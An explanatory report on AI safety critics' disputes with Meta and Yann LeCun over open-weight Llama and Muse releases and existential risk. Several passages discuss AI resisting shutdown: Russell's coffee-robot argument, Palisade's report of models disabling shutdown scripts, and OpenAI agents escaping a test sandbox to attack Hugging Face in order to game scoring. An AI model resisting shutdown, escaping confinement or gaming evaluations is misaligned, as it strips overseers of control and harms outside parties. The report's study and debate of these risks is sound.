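# AI safety researchers' criticism of Meta over catastrophic AI risk

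## Meta's AI work and the researchers who criticized it

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is one of the largest developers of artificial intelligence. Between 2023 and 2025 it built Llama, a family of language models (the kind of system that runs a chatbot), and let almost anyone download them. Some researchers and campaigners who worry about disasters from advanced AI criticized this as reckless. They also criticized Meta's 2025 safety policy and argued for years with Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, who considered their worst fears baseless.

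LeCun has left Meta, the company now keeps its most capable models on its own servers, and in November 2026 the executive who runs its AI work warned publicly that people could lose control of the technology. Nobody has established whether the critics contributed to these changes, and companies also change course for commercial reasons.

A trained model amounts to a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has the file can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the files of their leading models private and let customers send requests over the internet. Meta published the Llama files, a practice known as open weights. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* explains that developers can take the trained parameters of an open-weight model and modify them, while a proprietary model stays under its creator's control. Someone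 with two expensive Apple desktop computers can download the model in that report, run it at home, and retrain it on any text they like without dealing with Meta again.

Meta calls this "open source", which annoys many programmers. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose’*, noted the common complaint that the Llama models don't meet the strict definition. Meta's licences put conditions on use, and the company did not publish the training data, so "open weights" is the more exact term.

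### LeCun's post and its limits

LeCun joined the company, then named Facebook, in 2013. According to Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years*, he came to lead its research lab, FAIR (now short for Fundamental AI Research), and was also a professor at New York University. In 2018 he won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with two other professors. In a LinkedIn post reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*, he said he had spent five years as FAIR's director and then seven as chief AI scientist.

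LeCun had less executive power than his later title suggests. After 2018 other managers ran FAIR, and Joelle Pineau led it through most of the Llama years. Researchers at FAIR built the first LLaMA, but in February 2023 Meta set up a separate product group for generative AI, which built Llama 2 and the models after it. LeCun managed neither team. The company's leadership decided whether to publish weights, and Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, had the final say and defended the policy under his own name.

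LeCun had the standing to argue for open release inside Meta, and he also argued for it publicly, on social media and, in September 2023, before the Senate Intelligence Committee. Outsiders can't easily judge how much his advice influenced Zuckerberg. Not every LeCun post was a statement of Meta's policy, and Meta might still have released the Llama weights if someone in his position had shared the critics' concerns.

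By the middle of 2025 LeCun had lost influence even as an adviser. Zuckerberg moved every AI team at Meta into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Alexandr Wang its head. "Superintelligence" means AI that surpasses human intelligence across all domains, which did not yet exist when Zuckerberg chose the name. Wang had founded Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, and Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of it, McKay reported in *Meta Goes All-In on ‘Superintelligence’ with Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang*. LeCun, who had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, now reported to Wang. In October 2025 Meta laid off AI staff, and the cuts fell disproportionately on FAIR, according to Storyboard18. It also reported that LeCun and Meta differed over research, as Meta was investing in large language models and he thought such models could never become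 properly intelligent.

That disagreement is about which technology works and has little to do with LeCun's dispute with the safety researchers. It was reason enough for him to leave even if nobody had ever criticized him over extinction. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), works on "world models", systems meant to understand physics and keep a persistent memory. In December 2025, Smith (2025) reported talks that would value the company at about $3.5 billion before launch. It has since raised more than $1 billion in seed money, according to Global Finance's *Ex-Meta Chief AI Scientist Launches Startup*. LeCun said that Meta would be a partner.

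### Chronology

- March 2023: an anonymous user posts a link to the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, on the web forum 4chan.
- July 2023: Meta publishes the weights of Llama 2 and permits most commercial use.
- July 2024: Meta publishes Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Zuckerberg issues an essay in favour of open release.
- February 2025: Meta publishes its Frontier AI Framework, a written policy on catastrophic risks from its models.
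- 30 June 2025: Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, reports the reorganization around superintelligence under Wang.
- July 2025: Zuckerberg writes that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan reported at the time.
- November 2025: LeCun announces that he will leave at the end of the year to found AMI Labs.
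- 8 April 2026: Meta launches Muse Spark without releasing its weights and publishes a second policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it describes in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).
- 10 August 2026: Meta releases the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a single graphics card, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.
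- 15 October 2026: Meta releases the weights of a larger model in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).
- 22 November 2026: Wang warns on X that humanity might not keep control of superintelligence, as Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reported the next day.

Meta released an open-weight model in August 2026, after appearing in April to have given up open weights. Muse Spark, the first major model from Wang's unit, ran Meta's AI app and website in the United States at its launch, according to The Daily Upside's *Anthropic Curbs Rollout of AI Skeleton Key While Meta Regains Model Momentum*. Meta kept its weights private for six months. The August model, Muse Glimmer, has about 30 billion parameters. Meta's engineers built it by distillation, training it on the output of the larger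 Muse Spark, and published it under Apache 2.0, a licence with very few conditions, according to マイナビニュース's *Meta、PCで動く300億パラメータAI「Muse Glimmer」公開 AIモデルのオープン化を再加速* (2026).

The October release was far bigger, with 816 billion parameters, of which the model uses 42 billion at a time. It came from a later version than the April model, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows. Meta gave it additional safety training to suit use outside the company's own services, according to عرب 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), and kept its strongest models, the Muse Wonder line, available only through those services. At the end of 2026, the top of Meta's range was therefore closed, though much of the rest was open.

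### What the critics are afraid of

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as a small group using a model's help to make and release a pathogen that kills a hundred thousand people. An existential risk is worse because it threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. The pathogen attack would fall far short of an existential disaster, since the survivors would recover. An existential disaster could happen without any deaths if AI systems made every important decision and no one could ever overrule them again, even if everybody lived comfortably.

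Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer correct, constrain or shut down an AI system. For example, a company might tell its software agent to stop, then find that the agent has already copied itself to rented computers elsewhere and is still working. This can happen on a small scale without being a catastrophe, and the company might soon find the copies. The critics worry about a system capable enough that nobody finds them. Meta says it tested Muse Spark for this kind of autonomy before the April launch and found that the model had too little to pose the risk.

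Wang warned that humans could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. One step in this process would be a model designing a better training method for its successor. Human researchers can still check a single step, but they may be unable to keep up if AI systems take a thousand in a month.

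Arguments about misuse depend mostly on uplift, the amount by which a model improves a person's ability to carry out a harmful task. Suppose a chemistry student would need a year to work out how to make a nerve agent with a search engine, but only a month with a chatbot. The uplift is eleven months. If the chatbot only repeats what the student could have found with the search engine in the same afternoon, its uplift is close to zero, however alarming the answer looks.

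### The critics

The critics covered here belong to what people loosely call the AI safety community: researchers, nonprofits, forum writers and campaigners who work on reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The community has no membership list or spokesman. Meta's other critics, including regulators, parents and privacy lawyers, are outside the scope of this report.

Some of these critics mainly read what AI companies publish and say what is wrong with it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that covers the week's AI news, including Meta's, at great length. Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch, a website that scored the leading companies on their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit best known for its March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, also publishes grades for AI companies.

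Others organize or lobby. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which wants an international halt to the development of the most powerful models, and in September 2023 she held a protest at Meta's office in San Francisco. The Center for AI Policy, which shut down in 2025, lobbied in Washington for a law requiring developers of advanced AI to hold a licence. ControlAI, which began in London, asks legislators to prohibit superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the oldest of these organizations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. MIRI now argues that no one should build superintelligence under anything like present conditions and that governments need a treaty to prevent it.

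These critics disagree with each other on major questions, so their criticism of Meta does not represent a single position of the AI safety community. MIRI and Elmore want the leading companies to stop building AI, while Stein-Perlman's scoring compares how carefully the companies build it, on the assumption that they will continue. Elmore has publicly attacked safety researchers who take jobs at AI companies, which puts her at odds with a large part of her own community. The critics also disagree about open weights. Nolan described a long debate among AI safety experts over whether open or closed models are the more responsible choice. Some safety researchers depend on published weights for their experiments because they cannot examine the inside of a model that they can reach only through a company's website.

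### Three targets

The critics attacked LeCun's opinions, Meta's release policy and its written safety policy. These are easy to confuse because LeCun was the public face of all three for two years, but success for the critics would mean something different in each case.

LeCun's opinions about existential risk were his own. Persuading him would have removed a prominent opponent from the public debate, but would not by itself have changed any licence. He has not been persuaded. On 15 November 2026, when he no longer represented Meta, he wrote that catastrophe scenarios are ridiculous to anyone who understands how things work in the real world, according to iProUP's *El jefe de IA de Meta advierte que la humanidad podría perder* (2026). Wang published his warning one week later. The public position of Meta's most senior AI figure had completely reversed because Wang now held that role instead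 of LeCun. There is no sign in either post that its author had changed his mind.

Meta decides whether to release weights one model at a time, and Zuckerberg can change the policy for the next model at any time, but he cannot recall weights that other people have already downloaded. A critic who wanted the Llama weights kept private in 2023 could have counted the launch of Muse Spark as the outcome they had asked for, but only until October 2026.

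A safety policy sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Meta had not published one until February 2025. A policy can be strict or weak whether or not the developer releases its models' weights. Meta wrote in April 2026 that the standards in its second framework apply to open models, closed models and models offered through controlled access, so Muse Spark could move from private to public within the year without Meta having to change those standards.

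## LeCun's arguments against existential risk and the replies

LeCun was arguing against fears of an AI catastrophe before Llama existed, mostly in Facebook threads, posts on X, lectures and interviews. He has never set out his case from beginning to end, so critics have to piece it together. His four claims are that language models won't lead to human-level AI, that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, that engineers will correct dangerous designs as they go, as they did with cars and aircraft, and that a defensive AI will beat any hostile one that still appears.

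### Language models as a dead end

A large language model (LLM) learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and LeCun thinks a machine can't learn enough about the world that way. In a post of 5 February 2023, reprinted in the linguistics blog entry *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024), he wrote that AI would have to reach cat level and dog level before human level, and that the field was nowhere near doing so. When a researcher leaving OpenAI called in May 2024 for work on controlling machines much smarter than people, LeCun replied that the field first needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine smarter than a house cat. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he thinks cats have a mental model of the physical world, a persistent memory, some reasoning ability and an ability to plan, and that language models lack all four.

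LeCun was just as blunt in 2025, when he said on a podcast that nobody would get to human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", a remark that Smith quoted. LeCun's alternative is the world models that AMI Labs is working on, which are supposed to predict the state of the world after a given action. A machine with such a model can compare the predicted results of several actions and take the best one, which is what LeCun means by planning.

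Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, agreed with LeCun that language models are a dead end but still put the chance that AI causes human extinction within fifty years above 10 percent. AI research is much broader than language models, so other lines of research would continue if that one failed. Byrnes also pointed out that if astronomers found a giant meteor on course to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. By Byrnes's account, LeCun allowed in 2023 that human-level AI might arrive much sooner than that, in five to twenty years, from research such as his own.

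Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, often uses an example from nuclear physics to warn people who say that superintelligent AI will never happen. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived the neutron chain reaction the next day. The example is a weak argument against LeCun, because he doubts one method of building superintelligent AI and has never said that the goal is out of reach.

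### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued against the fear that AI would seek power. They said people associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors rise to the top of their groups. In their view, intelligence only supplies the means to a goal. Animals try to survive because natural selection gave them that instinct, but AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they can be highly intelligent without a drive to survive. Orangutans and elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet the females of both show little interest in dominance, which Zador and LeCun suspected has more to do with testosterone than intelligence.

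Few safety researchers would dispute the biology, but the danger they describe doesn't depend on a lust for power. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down, because both help with almost any goal. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, a commenter named Elliot Olds made this argument. Olds wrote that an AI told to make money on the stock market will resist shutdown because it can't make money while it's off. He added that he had never seen LeCun address the point.

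Russell joined in with an example that he considered beyond dispute. Take a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that picks actions one after another to collect a reward. The robot in it gets a reward for fetching coffee and for nothing else. A human in the model has some probability *p*, however small, of switching the robot off before it gets back. The robot has a button that switches off the human. If we set the value of a delivered coffee at 1, its two options come out as follows:

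- Leave the human alone, and the expected reward is 1 − *p*.
- Press the button first, and the expected reward is 1.

The robot therefore presses the button whenever *p* is above zero. At a 1 percent risk of shutdown, disabling a person gains it only a hundredth of a coffee on average, but nothing in the model penalizes this. Russell stressed that he had not put in any hatred, love of power or survival instinct. The robot resists shutdown only because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task.

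LeCun said that he understood the argument but thought it applied only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them moronic objectives with no safeguards. He added that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself and you can turn it off. He compared the worry to pointing out that cars without brakes would kill people, which is why manufacturers fit brakes.

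His safeguard can be added to Russell's model as a penalty *c* for disabling the human. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − *c*, so the robot leaves the human alone as long as *c* is larger than *p*. Zador argued instead that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If the attack has a probability *q* of ruining the coffee run, the robot gains from it only if *q* is smaller than *p*.

Both fixes work in the toy model but have trouble outside it. Zador's depends on people being able to retaliate, so it gets weaker as the machine gets stronger. For LeCun's to work, the designers must have thought of everything that deserves a penalty. A robot penalized for disabling the human may still hide from the human or persuade the human not to switch it off. Zador himself gave another example when he wrote that a truly omnipotent robot would have no need to kill anyone, since it could put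 an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He meant this to be reassuring, but Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid.

LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives do, and asked how else one could explain the lack of domination among orangutans. The orangutan example shows that a fairly intelligent animal can get by without much appetite for power, but not that AI companies' training methods will produce an AI like that. The Scientific American article also concedes that male orangutans sometimes fight over females.

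Alex Turner, who was trying to prove instrumental convergence as a theorem that autumn, later complained that the whole thread was confused. He thought the participants should have been estimating how likely it is, given the real world and what we can guess about a machine's objective, that seeking power is the best policy, or that training would produce a machine that seeks it. Russell's example shows that seeking power can be the best policy. It doesn't show whether a trained system would find that policy, and LeCun made a fair point about this in 2019. He wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that developers trained a system in advance, after which it carried out its task without reference to the objective.

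### Correcting machines as problems appear

LeCun expects AI to go through mistakes like those of earlier technologies. He told Russell that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. He also thinks machines will be easier to correct than people, because an engineer can rewrite a machine's objective directly, while parents and legislators can only shape a person's aims from outside, through upbringing and punishment.

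LeCun's example was his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier, because both had bad side effects. He thought this unremarkable, since the company had noticed a problem and fixed it. Russell thought it proved his case, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to software that wasn't very smart but was extremely powerful, reaching billions of people for hours a day. LeCun held that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such", but Russell pointed to the oil companies, which nobody had designed to threaten humanity and which had spent decades outmanoeuvring everyone who tried to restrain them.

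Late in the thread, LeCun set out what he thought everyone could accept: nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives, and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. He suggested that the real disagreement was over the chance of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to be an existential threat, with an objective that nobody could modify. This states the disagreement well, but it also exposes a weakness in his position. A machine pursuing almost any objective has a reason to stop people from changing that objective, for the same reason that it avoids shutdown, and people can correct the machine only if it doesn't prevent them. Russell had made a similar criticism in 2016 of people who propose simply switching off a dangerous machine, "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility".

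Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, agreed that people have more control over machines than over each other. But he worried that a badly chosen objective, which does limited, local damage in a weak system, could threaten a whole society in a very powerful one and leave little time to react. Aviation became safe because investigators could study each crash, but that method wouldn't work after an accident that left no one to investigate it.

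In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun outlined a machine that uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions, scores each prediction with built-in and trainable cost functions, and picks the action with the best score. The built-in costs are supposed to keep it obedient. Byrnes thinks this wouldn't work and would instead produce human-level AIs "pursuing their own interests with callous disregard for humanity". He says this is probably the biggest single reason he and LeCun disagree. Nobody has built the machine, so neither view has been tested. But the design is much closer to Russell's coffee robot than a chatbot is, because it searches for whichever action best serves an objective. Russell's argument therefore becomes more relevant if LeCun is right about how the field will progress.

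### Defensive AI

In 2019 LeCun proposed that if all this fails and someone ends up with a hostile superintelligence, people could build a second machine whose only job is to neutralize the first. He wrote that, given similar computing power, the second machine "will win every time" because specialized machines always beat general ones. He thought of these machines as police with jurisdiction only over other AI systems. At the Munk Debate in 2023, he argued similarly that criminals and terrorists would fail because the good guys would have better AI.

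Byrnes objected that good people can't use powerful good AIs to stop bad ones if nobody knows how to make a powerful good AI, and the dispute is about whether anyone does. A police AI as capable as its target, built by the same people with the same methods, might have the same faults. Zador had made a similar suggestion in the 2019 thread, proposing special "protector robots" to stop other robots from killing humans. Russell called Zador's solution "frankly terrifying" and supposed that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio took Russell to mean that defensive robots would have weapons as well as possibly misaligned values.

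A milder version of the idea has one AI supervise another. LeCun suggested that if a machine became too clever for people to set its objective properly, an equally clever machine could set it, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs". In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network, the generator, produces fake images while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, who had helped invent GANs, wasn't convinced. He replied that discriminators tend to be biased and that a generator trained against a fixed one ends up exploiting it, typically by producing the same output over and over. He thought the problem could be researched but was by no means solved.

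LeCun's confidence that the defence wins is also hard to reconcile with his observation, in the same comment, that a virus is infinitely less intelligent than you and can still kill you. He meant this to show that a superintelligent machine would have physical weaknesses, but it also shows that the more intelligent side doesn't always win. A defensive AI would have to find a pathogen, produce a treatment and get it to everybody in time, while the attacker only has to release the pathogen.

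### Which claims the conclusion needs

LeCun concludes that the danger is too small to justify slowing AI development. His claim that language models are a dead end adds little support for this conclusion. Even if he is right about them, some other design may still reach human-level AI, and he hopes to build it. If he is wrong, the systems built from language models might still be docile. His being right would give people more time, but whether that makes them safer depends on how they use it.

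LeCun's argument about motives is stronger, since it works against the film plot in which a computer wakes up and decides to rule, but it doesn't work against the coffee robot. For that he needs the claim about correction, and his conclusion mostly depends on that claim. Defensive AI is the backup if correction fails, but it requires at least one powerful system that people have already made safe, so the two claims would tend to fail together.

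Correction also has to work very reliably. Bengio guessed in 2019 that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk. LeCun has never endorsed that number, and at the Munk Debate he put the risk at about that of an asteroid wiping people out. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that an asteroid or comet has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. A residual risk of 0.1 percent would be a thousand times larger. Car brakes and seat belts are a poor model for that level of reliability, particularly because every developer would have to achieve it, including the careless ones. In 2019 LeCun answered the concern about human stupidity mostly by saying that people wouldn't be so stupid. Bengio has asked how anyone could guarantee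 that no single person would act stupidly or greedily and release a dangerous system.

### The Munk Debate

The two sides debated before a large audience on 22 June 2023 as part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio spoke for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. LeCun opposed it with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

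The opponents disagreed with each other. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible and said that people would keep it under control. Mitchell thought that no such AI would exist in the foreseeable future, that the fears were ungrounded speculation, and that discussing them distracted from present harms such as misinformation and bias.

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it, and 92 percent said they were willing to change their minds. Afterwards, support fell to 61 percent, or 63 percent by another account. Safety advocates who had expected an easy win were dismayed.

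The drop between the two votes is weaker evidence of changed minds than it appears. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email, and nobody outside the organization knows how many people answered. At least one attendee couldn't get the voting page to load. The drop could be entirely due to people who enjoyed seeing the doomsayers challenged being a little more likely to answer the email.

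The side that starts with a majority also has more supporters to lose. If both sides were equally persuasive and 10 percent of each camp switched, support for the motion would fall from 67 percent to about 64, because it started with twice as many supporters as opponents. A fall to 61 would require only about 18 percent of each camp to switch. The vote therefore can't reliably show which side won over more people, and even a flawless vote would have measured only how one self-selected audience reacted to four speakers on one evening, not whether the motion was true.

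In post-mortems of the debate, some safety advocates thought that Mitchell and LeCun had relied on familiar points, such as that people have always panicked about new technology, while Bengio and Tegmark needed the audience to follow an unfamiliar chain of reasoning. LeCun may also have benefited from appearing beside Mitchell, because he seemed moderate by comparison. The advocates suggested opening with instrumental goals and basing every answer on them. A listener sceptical of AI doom found Tegmark the weakest of the four, partly because he kept asking his opponents for probabilities, which is normal in safety circles but grating elsewhere.

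Byrnes blamed both sides for talking past each other. All four debaters kept drifting from whether the threat exists to how soon dangerous AI might arrive or what governments should do about it. He was particularly annoyed with Bengio, who came close to conceding that the risk only matters if such AI is less than twenty years away. LeCun and his opponents also meant different things by "threat". Fires rarely spread through modern cities because cities have fire codes and a fire department. An outside observer can reasonably say that city-wide fires aren't much of a problem, but the fire chief shouldn't think so. LeCun said that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that somebody would solve it.

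### "Complete B.S."

LeCun and Bengio argued again later in 2023, after LeCun posted on Facebook urging the "silent majority" of AI scientists who trusted the technology to speak up. The post drew more than 150 comments. According to VentureBeat, Bengio replied that nobody yet understood how to design safe, powerful AI, called for major investment in safety and governance, and compared the open release of powerful systems to giving away dangerous weapons. LeCun said that engineers should design AI to be safe instead of imagining catastrophes, that plenty of money was already going into safety, and that AI exists to enhance human intelligence and isn't a weapon. Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins and Microsoft, agreed with Bengio's comparison.

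Little in this exchange was new, but Bengio had changed his emphasis since 2019, when he was mediating between LeCun and Russell and thought it reasonable to expect that people would eventually solve the problem. By 2023 he wanted to restrict access to the most powerful systems. He said at the Munk Debate that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind about how far off human-level AI was. LeCun saw the same systems and changed his views much less, which suggests that the claim about language models matters to the argument in practice, even though his conclusion doesn't logically depend on it.

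LeCun's most quoted line comes from a Wall Street Journal interview of 11 October 2024. TechSpot reported that he answered "complete B.S." when asked whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity. But as Mind Matters quoted the interview, the reporter asked whether we should fear that AIs will *soon* grow so powerful that they pose a hazard. LeCun's answer to that question follows from his low opinion of language models, and many people who take existential risk seriously would also have said no in 2024. If the question had not included "soon", he would have been denying that AI could ever become smart enough to threaten humanity, a stronger claim that nothing in the Journal article supports.

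### His forecasts and the systems of 2025 and 2026

LeCun has been wrong about what language models could learn. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text alone would ever learn what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table, because no text explains anything so obvious. He joked that even a "GPT-5000" would fail. Within a year, ChatGPT was answering such questions correctly.

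His forecasts about the physical world have held up better. At Davos in January 2026, he granted that existing systems could pass the bar exam and write code, but asked where the domestic robots and fully self-driving cars were (Fortune, 2026). In July he called language models "completely useless" on signals such as video from industrial sensors, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026). On 29 October he and Randall Balestriero posted a study in which, they say, a small model with well-chosen training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*, 2026). If the result survives scrutiny, it would support his view that size is the wrong thing to pursue, but it wouldn't show what the larger model can do with a computer terminal.

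One mathematical proof, if correct, would be very hard to reconcile with LeCun's picture of a language model as a machine that repeats what people already know. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, while working with the company's Claude model. Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* says the work has passed several important computer checks, and cites a Scientific American report that independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes the claim as unverified.

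In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun said that AI merely reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He presented the exception as minor, but AI research consists largely of mathematics and software development. If recursive self-improvement is possible at all, these are the two skills it would need most, and a system could have them without being able to load a dishwasher. So LeCun may well be right that language models will never have a mind like a human's or even a cat's, and the problem that worries safety researchers could still arise.

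### Evidence about motives

None of this bears on whether a capable machine would resist correction. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis doesn't show whether the system that helped find it would let someone switch it off. To learn that, researchers have to look at how AI systems behave when something blocks their goals.

Palisade Research, a California nonprofit, reported in 2025 that several leading language models sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut them down before they had finished a set of simple problems. Some did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown, behavior much like that of the coffee robot. Researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the test with a prompt stating that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, and the models they tested complied. LeCun could fairly call that instruction a brake, and adding it took only one sentence. Russell could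 just as fairly reply that nobody had trained these models to value their survival, yet they interfered with the shutdown until someone thought to add that instruction.

A much bigger case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incident didn't worry him. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. OpenAI was supposed to have confined them to sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments, but he called these "leaky and horribly designed". He thought the incident was totally preventable and blamed poor human oversight.

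His description is probably accurate, and it fits Russell's argument well. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Nobody had given them a wish to dominate. They had a task, and breaking into another company looked like a way to do better at it. This counts against the inference that AI systems won't behave dangerously because they have no drive to dominate, though it doesn't undermine the premise that they lack that drive. LeCun's 2019 observation that AI systems weren't autonomous enough for the question to come up also no longer holds.

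The incident gives both sides some evidence about correction. The damage was limited and OpenAI changed its practices afterwards, which is how LeCun says engineering progresses. But the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's technical report says the company found out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. LeCun also told Forlini that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. This is close to the condition he set in 2019, when he said that instrumental convergence would matter only if the people clever enough to build superintelligence were also ridiculously stupid about safeguards.

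### LeCun since leaving Meta

LeCun hasn't changed his conclusion since he left Meta. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he again used the phrase "complete BS", this time for the belief that language models will reach human-level intelligence. He said the industry had bet hundreds of billions of dollars on that belief. He sounded slightly milder in June, when he allowed in Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". He also predicted that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", borrowing a phrase from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. That prediction can be checked at the end of 2027.

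On 16 September, at Sciences Po in Paris, LeCun answered Amodei's call to slow the development of the most advanced models. He said that language models are very limited and that this type of technology is "not a viable path" to systems with human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026). In Seoul the next month, he restated the engineering argument, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet, and that no all-powerful system can suddenly appear and take over because AI improves gradually in many fields. He did not answer Bengio's old worry there that more powerful systems leave less time to react. Gradual progress wouldn't remove that worry, because it can still be too fast for the people who are supposed to supervise it.

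LeCun now often questions his opponents' motives. In 2023 he called people who warned of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers" and said that those terrified of human-level AI were rarely the ones who built AI models. The forum writer jai replied with a list of worried people who did build them, starting with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, and including the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The list refutes the claim that experts don't take the danger seriously, though it can't show that the worried experts are right.

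In October 2026 LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", that effective altruism, the philanthropic movement many of them come from, is "super toxic", and that Amodei is "completely deluded". In November he said that Amodei had been exaggerating the danger for years to get open models restricted and benefit Anthropic, according to Jagran's *AI के भविष्य पर छिड़ी बहस*, and he pointed to Amodei's testimony to American legislators in July 2023 about the risks of open models. The two accusations fit together poorly, since Amodei would believe his own warnings if he were deluded. Anthropic does stand to gain if governments restrict its open competitors, so its warnings deserve extra scrutiny. But neither accusation answers Russell's argument, and commercial motives don't explain Hinton's warnings well, since he left his job at Google in May 2023 to speak openly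 about the danger.

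## What Zuckerberg and Wang have said about catastrophic risk

Critics often accuse Meta of dismissing catastrophic risk, but this is much truer of LeCun, who denied that the danger was real, than of Zuckerberg or Wang. In most of his statements since 2024, Zuckerberg has accepted that advanced AI could do great harm and argued that giving the technology to everyone is the best protection. In September 2026 he added that AI companies don't need to agree on a slower pace, because each already has good reasons to be careful. Wang backed Zuckerberg at the time, but two months later he was warning about loss of control in words that many of Meta's critics could have used.

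Anyone who wants to change Meta's conduct has to answer these positions separately. Evidence that AI is dangerous counts against LeCun's position, but Zuckerberg could accept all of it and conclude that more people should have the technology. A critic who persuaded him otherwise would still have to show that one company can't manage the danger alone.

### The 2024 letter

Zuckerberg published a letter in favour of open release alongside Llama 3.1 in July 2024. TIME reported that he considered most of the safety worries unfounded, so the letter contains some denial, but it mainly argues that wide access makes people safer. He distinguished unintentional from intentional harm. On unintentional harm, he argued that more people can inspect and improve a transparent system, which he said was why open-source software had historically been more secure. On intentional harm, he argued that governments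 and big companies have far more computing power than criminals, so if everyone had models of about the same generation, the large actors could use theirs to police the small ones.

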